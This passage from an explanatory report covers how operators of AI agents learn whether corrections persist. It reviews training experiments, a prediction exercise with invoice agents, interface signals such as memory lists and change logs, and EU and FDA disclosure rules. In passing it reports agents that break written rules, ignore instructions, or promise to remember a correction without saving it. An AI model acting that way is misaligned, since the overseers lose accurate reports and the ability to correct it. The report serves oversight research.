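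Once they could choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still performed better than in trials without the aid. The aid itself may have helped, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the training. The partial return to old habits also suggests that one practice session may not be enough. And because the training required people to use the aid more, the result doesn't show that practice would make an operator check an agent more.

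Longer professional training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets a target-identification task. The cadets gave a first answer, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were better than members of the public of similar age and education at judging when to trust the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training in AI and high-stakes decisions may explain this but say they can't prove it. People who choose a military career and expect to use such systems may also differ from the public in other ways.

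### What the more successful lessons had in common

The studies differ too much for a fair ranking, but it helps to compare what they taught.

| Study | What people learned or practised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | How the assistant produced suggestions | Better understanding, more errors in the letters |
| Kulesza and colleagues | How the service chose music and used feedback | Better understanding, no clear gain in satisfaction |
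| AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety | What the cruise control could and could not do in various situations | Faster reactions when it missed a hazard |
| Novakazi and colleagues | What each driving mode did and where it worked | Many errors, but no untaught group for comparison |
| Druce and colleagues | When and why the AI failed, with contrasting examples | Better decisions about when to use it |
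| Patton and colleagues | Collecting evidence and using the aid | Better performance than without the aid |

Facts about how a system works seem to help when they let a person predict what it will do next. A driver who knows that her cruise control may not respond to a slow motorcycle can get ready to brake when she sees one. But knowing that a language model's suggestions pass through a filter doesn't help anyone find a misspelt word.

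Telling an operator that "the model's weights don't change during use" may not help her much. The statement is true of most products, but she could wrongly conclude that no correction ever lasts. Teaching her which corrections carry over to a new session would be more useful.

Examples of failure may work better than warnings because they are harder to reconcile with a mistaken belief. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, an early failure made students more careful, which supports this. But examples of failure alone could teach people to reject a useful system, as some of the StarCraft players did after a few bad rounds. The contrasting examples also showed them where the system worked.

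The case for practice in checking is weaker, because only the ship study, out of the six, focused on practising a habit, and it was a different habit from checking for errors.

### A training exercise about learning

An exercise could combine all three approaches by asking operators to predict whether a corrected error will return and then showing them the result. It would use copies of real invoices in a test account, so mistakes would do no harm.

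Suppose the invoice agent books a supplier's "R" as "reduced rate" in nine out of ten attempts. The trainer would measure this rate beforehand. The exercise would then have four steps:

1. The operator corrects the agent in the chat and sees it book the next invoice correctly.
2. She writes down how likely she thinks the error is to return in a new session, and why.
3. She runs the same invoice in ten new sessions and counts the errors.
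4. She restores the original settings, puts the correction in the shared instruction file instead, and repeats the prediction and the test.

The trainer could measure her accuracy with the Brier score, a standard way to grade predictions:

score = average of (predicted chance of an error − what happened)²

Each session is coded as 1 if the error returned and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If an operator predicts a 10 per cent chance and the error returns in nine of the ten sessions, she scores 0.73. A prediction of 90 per cent would have scored 0.09. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

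The two corrections give her contrasting examples of the same error on the same invoice. Further rounds could use a colleague's account, or another supplier for whom "R" does mean reduced rate, to test whether the agent applies the new rule too widely. The exercise should include both corrections that last and corrections that don't, because if they all failed, she might learn only that correcting the agent is pointless.

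She can learn from the exercise where to put a correction and which invoices need checking most. It should not teach her to stop checking after a successful test. Ten correct invoices can't establish that the error rate is below 2 per cent, the level at which checks stop being worthwhile under the costs assumed earlier.

Researchers could find out which part of the training works by randomly assigning operators to four groups. The first would read about weights, context and stored memory, the second would watch recordings of errors that did or did not recur, and the third would do the exercise. The fourth would get ordinary instruction in using the software. All four lessons should be the same length, to avoid the problem with the two videos about the writing assistant.

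To judge the results, the researchers would plant repeats of corrected errors in the operators' work over the following weeks and count how many each group caught. A quiz would not be enough, because people who understood the writing assistant better still accepted more of its mistakes. The researchers would also record the time each group spent on checks, since an operator who checked everything would catch most errors but might waste a lot of time.

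If the readers did well on the quiz but caught no more errors than the fourth group, knowing how the system works would not be enough to improve oversight. If watching recordings worked as well as doing the exercise, deployers could use the cheaper recordings. Detecting a moderate difference between any two groups would take about 64 operators in each group, or 256 in all. The writing experiment had 24 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

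Even a successful lesson may go out of date. Novakazi and colleagues mention a similar criticism of driver training, that manufacturers change cars through software updates after people have learned to drive them. A vendor can likewise change how an agent saves or follows corrections. An operator who kept her test invoices could repeat the exercise after an update to see whether her predictions still held.

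## Interface signals and disclosure rules that show what has changed

An operator's training goes out of date when a vendor changes her agent, but the software she works in could show her the change as it happens. The table lists five signals, with invented wording, that an invoice agent's screen might display.

| Signal | What the operator might see | Mistaken belief it could correct |
|---|---|---|
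| List of stored memories | "Supplier A: R means reverse charge. Saved Monday." | The agent forgets everything, or nothing |
| Notice about a correction | "Applies until you close this session. Not saved for colleagues." | A remark in the chat is permanent and reaches everyone |
| Version label and change log | "New model since Monday, 10 p.m. Saved notes unchanged." | The agent is the same as last week, or changed because she corrected it |
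| Error rate over time | "Checked at random this month: 80. Wrong: 6." | The agent is steadily improving |
| Description of failures | "Often misreads tax codes that suppliers define themselves." | The agent is equally reliable on every invoice |

### A list of stored memories

Some of the people Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed thought a chatbot's memory ended with the conversation. A list of saved memories would show them notes from earlier chats, and it would show people who believe a chatbot never forgets how much is missing. The 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries mentioned earlier come from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* by Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026). Users sent 22,971 messages in the conversations that produced those entries, so only about one message in eleven led to an entry. Most of the others probably contained nothing worth keeping, but an operator can't assume the software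 will save her correction.

People may not read a list of what an agent has stored just because it is available. In the coding experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the people who could open their agent's notes file were the worst at judging what it had stored. The group using the new tool, MemoSync, did best, with an average accuracy of 93.6 per cent.

MemoSync brings up notes while the developer is working. When the agent has something to save, it proposes a note, which the developer can approve, edit or reject. Before each piece of work, the tool lists the notes the agent plans to use, and afterwards it marks each one as followed, unused or violated. People using it misjudged how far a note had affected the code by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, about half the error of people using automatic memory or the shared file. They also looked at the agent's memory about 70 times over four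 sessions, compared with 7 and 9 times respectively in those two groups. They did not rate the workload as heavier.

The experiment compared whole products, so it can't show which feature helped. The MemoSync group also built better applications, earning 59.8 per cent of the points, against 51.1 per cent with the shared file and 47.7 per cent with automatic memory. But the group was already ahead in the first session, when there was little stored memory to inspect, so the way the tool chose notes for the agent may explain more of that gain than the display does.

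A list can also grow too long to read. One of the nine developers who tried MemoSync for a week had previously kept a notes file of more than 2,000 lines. And a good display may encourage people to watch the agent less closely. Six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches as the week went on, and one "gradually felt confident enough to delegate complex tasks to it". That confidence may have been justified, as another developer returned after leaving the agent to work and found that the tool had flagged an instruction the agent had ignored, which they said they would previously have missed. The researchers did not measure whether the nine caught more of the agent's errors overall.

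### A notice about each correction

A notice could show whether the software saved a correction, for whom and for how long. An operator who sees "not saved for colleagues" has a reason to open the shared instruction file, which she might not do if the agent had only thanked her for the correction.

People find it hard to judge where a saved note applies, even when it is labelled. MemoSync labels each note as personal, for one project or for one session, but its users identified the scope correctly only 76.2 per cent of the time, not significantly more often than people with automatic memory. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that headings in the automatic summary, such as "Project Knowledge", already indicated the scope to that second group. Operators may do better with a sentence that states the consequence ("your colleague's agent will not use this") than with a category they have to interpret.

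*What should AI forget?* (2026) describes a test of Fence, a related design in which standing rules determine which categories of information an AI system may remember. Of 15 participants, 12 found Fence easier to interpret than ordinary memory controls, and the clearest gain was in understanding why the system had or hadn't saved something. Fence did not significantly reduce mental effort. These results are self-ratings, which may not reflect actual understanding, since users of the online radio service described earlier became more confident without understanding it better. Participants also wanted a way to verify Fence's decisions beyond the on-screen status. An operator can do this by running the same invoice in a new session.

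An accurate notice could still mislead an operator who takes "saved" to mean "fixed". Zhou and colleagues found that agents often break written rules. A clearer notice would be "Saved for future sessions. The agent may still make this error." The software that writes to the memory store should produce the notice, because an agent can promise to remember something without saving it.

Too many notices would be a nuisance. Some of the developers who tried MemoSync for a week wanted fewer requests for confirmation, and one thought the tool should store a clearly stated preference without asking. A short notice that needs no answer would address that complaint and still show where the correction went.

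### A version label and change log

A version label could stop an operator from assuming that the agent is the same as it was the day before, or from crediting her own correction for an improvement that came with a new model.

The label has to cover more than the model's name, because changes to the software around the model matter too. An invoice clerk needs to know that the agent may now behave differently, but she doesn't need the technical details.

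A log entry such as "improved accuracy" could do harm, since users often already assume that an update is an improvement. The log should instead list the kinds of invoice that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A deployer can find these by running both versions on the same test set.

The log must also be short enough to read. The fastest pace Cursor has described is a new version every five hours, at which a vendor could release more than 30 versions in a week. Operators would not study 30 entries, so the vendor or the deployer would have to pick out the changes that affect the operator's work.

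MemoSync's users worked with the same underlying model throughout the experiment, so their results don't show how people react to news of an update. A useful trial would introduce new errors halfway through, give one group a specific notice and another a vague one, and count how many new errors each group caught.

### A display of the measured error rate

An error-rate display would give an operator better evidence than her impression of the last few invoices. For the rate to be reliable, the software should choose invoices at random for a person to check. If the software counted only the errors that operators reported, the rate would fall whenever they stopped reporting.

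Small samples are the main difficulty. If the agent gets 8 per cent of invoices wrong and the operator checks 20 a week, about one week in five will show no errors. On a weekly graph, the agent would seem to improve and get worse when nothing had changed. Pooling a month's checks helps but still leaves a wide margin of error. If 6 of 80 invoices are wrong, the measured rate is 7.5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 15 per cent.

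The display should therefore show a range. Under the costs assumed earlier, checking every invoice is worthwhile if the error rate is above 2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than that, the operator would need to check 149 randomly chosen invoices in a row without finding an error, which would take more than seven weeks. Until then, the display could show "not enough evidence to reduce checks", which is easier to act on than a percentage.

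The graph should also mark the date of each update and start a new estimate from there, because results from the old version are weak evidence about the new version's errors. A problem with one supplier may still not show up in the overall rate, though splitting the figures by supplier makes each sample smaller.

Even a clear figure may not change what people do. In the experiments described earlier, false reliability figures changed people's opinions of an aid but hardly affected how they used it.

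### A description of where the system fails

An operator can act more easily on a description of which cases an AI gets wrong than on its average accuracy. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such descriptions with 225 crowdworkers. Each person did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked unaided, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's weaknesses.

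Every participant labelled 30 items. The researchers prepared the AI's answers in advance so that it got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. People in the third condition saw a warning beside each of the ten items in the weak groups, such as a sentence giving the AI's accuracy on that type of item. Overall the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, although the researchers had told participants it was 90 per cent accurate.

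| Task | Where the AI was weak | Accuracy with the AI and descriptions, compared with working unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words, and those with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher |
| Birds | Two similar wrens, and two similar woodpeckers | About 8 points higher |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers, and meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |

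People working unaided on the satellite task were already right about 90 per cent of the time and could spot the AI's errors without a warning, so there was little room for help. In the other two tasks, people did better with the AI and descriptions than with no AI, but the overall advantage over the AI alone was not significant in any task.

The warnings did help with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working unaided, apparently because they trusted the AI, and the warnings removed that loss. With the hotel reviews, the warnings did not help people correct the AI. Unaided participants were right only 56 per cent of the time, so people who were warned that the AI was probably wrong may still not have known what to do.

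They could have done much better by reversing the AI's answer on the ten flagged reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20 per cent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who did this and followed the AI on the ordinary reviews would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87 per cent, while participants with descriptions averaged about 70 per cent. The instruction "Check the supplier's own definition before accepting this code" would probably help an operator more than "20 per cent accurate", because it gives her a way to find the right answer.

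Cabrera and colleagues also think the warnings made people rely more on the AI for items without one. That was sensible in this experiment, where the AI was 95 per cent accurate on those items, but it could be dangerous if the list of weaknesses were incomplete. For example, an operator whose screen warns about tax codes may stop checking dates and then miss date errors introduced by an update. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each new model. That could spare people from discovering its faults through serious errors, but their AI never changed, so the experiment did not test this.

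### What people infer from partial information

Signals can replace one mistaken theory with another. Facebook's News Feed leaves out many posts by a user's friends, and people who didn't know this found other explanations for not seeing them. One explanation, that the user and the friend weren't close, appears in the title of Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*.

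In a further study, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of what the filter produced. Some saw an interface with "seams", visible hints about how the automation worked. The interviews revealed ten folk theories of the feed. People who saw the hints could quickly develop theories, and they made plans based on those theories.

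According to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017), notes on a talk by one of the researchers, a display of everything in people's networks held about three times as much as their usual feed. Some people had mistakenly believed that friends were ignoring their posts, and now realised that the friends had never seen them. The display did not explain why the filter had hidden posts, and people also formed new theories, for instance that Facebook had been wise to remove them.

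The same could happen with a memory list. An operator who sees a note about one supplier's tax code may conclude that the agent has learned how tax codes work. A side-by-side display of how the agent books the same invoice with and without the note might be more informative. Researchers should test any of these displays by asking people to predict what the agent will do next, since a person can quickly form a theory that is wrong.

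### Guidelines for designers

Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction cover signals that these experiments did not. They advise designers to show users how their actions will affect a system's later behaviour, and to notify users when its capabilities change. A product that followed these guidelines would give operators both a correction notice and a change log.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that consumers be able to see what an AI has stored about them, understand why it used a particular memory, and challenge or delete it. The paper predicts that this would make the product seem fairer and increase trust, but the prediction is untested.

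Some design advice could encourage the false belief that a system learns. In *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, Zhao and Xu (2025) sensibly recommend that systems communicate their limits, such as when a prediction rests on incomplete data. But they also call adaptability and learning the most striking differences between AI and other software, and write that feedback allows AI systems to "learn" from their mistakes. This is true of some products, but a designer who thought it was true of all of them might put a "teach me" button on an agent that doesn't retain feedback.

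### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act contains several duties that bear on what an operator knows. Most cover only high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments postponed those.

| Duty | Who must act | Which systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Provider and deployer | All AI systems | February 2025, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| Supply instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
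| Design for human oversight, including awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | Provider | High-risk | The same dates |
| Limit harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning (Article 15) | Provider | High-risk | The same dates |
| Assign oversight to competent, trained people (Article 26) | Deployer | High-risk | The same dates |

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires them to take measures to support its development. Lawmakers concluded that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), employers no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

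Bookkeeping is not a high-risk use, so the literacy duty is the only one in the table that would apply to the accounts department's invoice agent. A general course on AI might satisfy that duty without teaching staff what happens to the corrections they give the agent.

For high-risk systems, Article 13 comes closest to requiring a change log. The instructions must cover the system's capabilities, limitations and accuracy, according to a summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*. *Article 13* also requires them to describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had "pre-determined" when it first assessed whether the system met the rules. An operator can therefore learn from the instructions that the provider may retrain the system, but not whether it has done so since.

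Planning a change in advance also gives the provider a legal advantage. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A planned update can therefore alter the system's behaviour without counting as a substantial modification.

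Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness of this general human tendency could encourage an operator to question an answer, but it gives her no information about what has changed in her system.

Article 15 addresses a different danger, which arises when systems learn from data that their own outputs have influenced. Suppose a recruitment system keeps training on records of successful employees, and recruiters hire mostly the people it recommends. It would have little data on how applicants it ranked low perform in the job, so further training might strengthen a mistaken preference. The provider must reduce this risk as far as possible and take suitable measures against any such feedback loop. A recruiter might think the system improves with every hire when it is actually getting worse.

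The amendments did add a duty to pass on known failure modes, but only between companies. If a firm becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, for example by putting its own name on one, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failures. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

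Providers also lack much of the technical guidance they need to meet these duties. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the planned European standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. The rest were still in development.

### Planned updates to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

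In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommended that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose program reads chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and to release the new version only if it missed no more tumours than the old one. Planned updates can be the same everywhere or adapt the device to each hospital. If they differ by hospital, a radiologist who works at two hospitals might use two versions of what looks like the same product.

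The law allows the FDA to require labelling that supports safe use of the device as it changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Disclosure of ordinary updates to users is mostly recommended rather than required. The 2024 guidance advises manufacturers to state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know an update may affect its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should revise the labelling to describe the change and the device's current performance. It should also explain how it will inform users of changes, for instance through a version history.

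This is closer to a change log than the EU's description of planned changes, because it covers changes the manufacturer has made. But labelling includes manuals and other documents, which a radiologist may not open while reading a scan.

### Reaching the operator when she decides

In the EU rules, "operator" refers to companies such as providers and deployers, and "instructions for use" means information for the deployer. A clerk or recruiter therefore hears about a planned change only if her employer passes it on. Even then, she may read about it months before the decision it affects.

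Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct approach in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six interface features that regulators could require, including a memory that users can inspect and edit. A rule could also limit how many clicks it takes to reach the memory, so that developers don't bury it in a settings menu. Laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails are a precedent.

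Feng and colleagues recommend starting with features that companies have little commercial reason to offer, and testing the effects on users in case a rule backfires. They based their proposal on an analysis of existing products and did not measure whether any of the six features improves oversight. A law could guarantee operators access to a memory list in two clicks, but the people with a shared notes file in the MemoSync experiment already had that access and seldom used it.

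Signals will probably work better if they appear beside the work they affect, as the warnings did in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. An invoice screen might show no warning most of the time, then display this beside one supplier's invoice: "You corrected this tax code on Monday. The model has changed since then, and nobody has checked an invoice from this supplier." The operator would know which invoice to open and why. A trial of such a message should also count the errors operators catch on invoices without one, because they may start to assume the agent is right whenever no warning appears.
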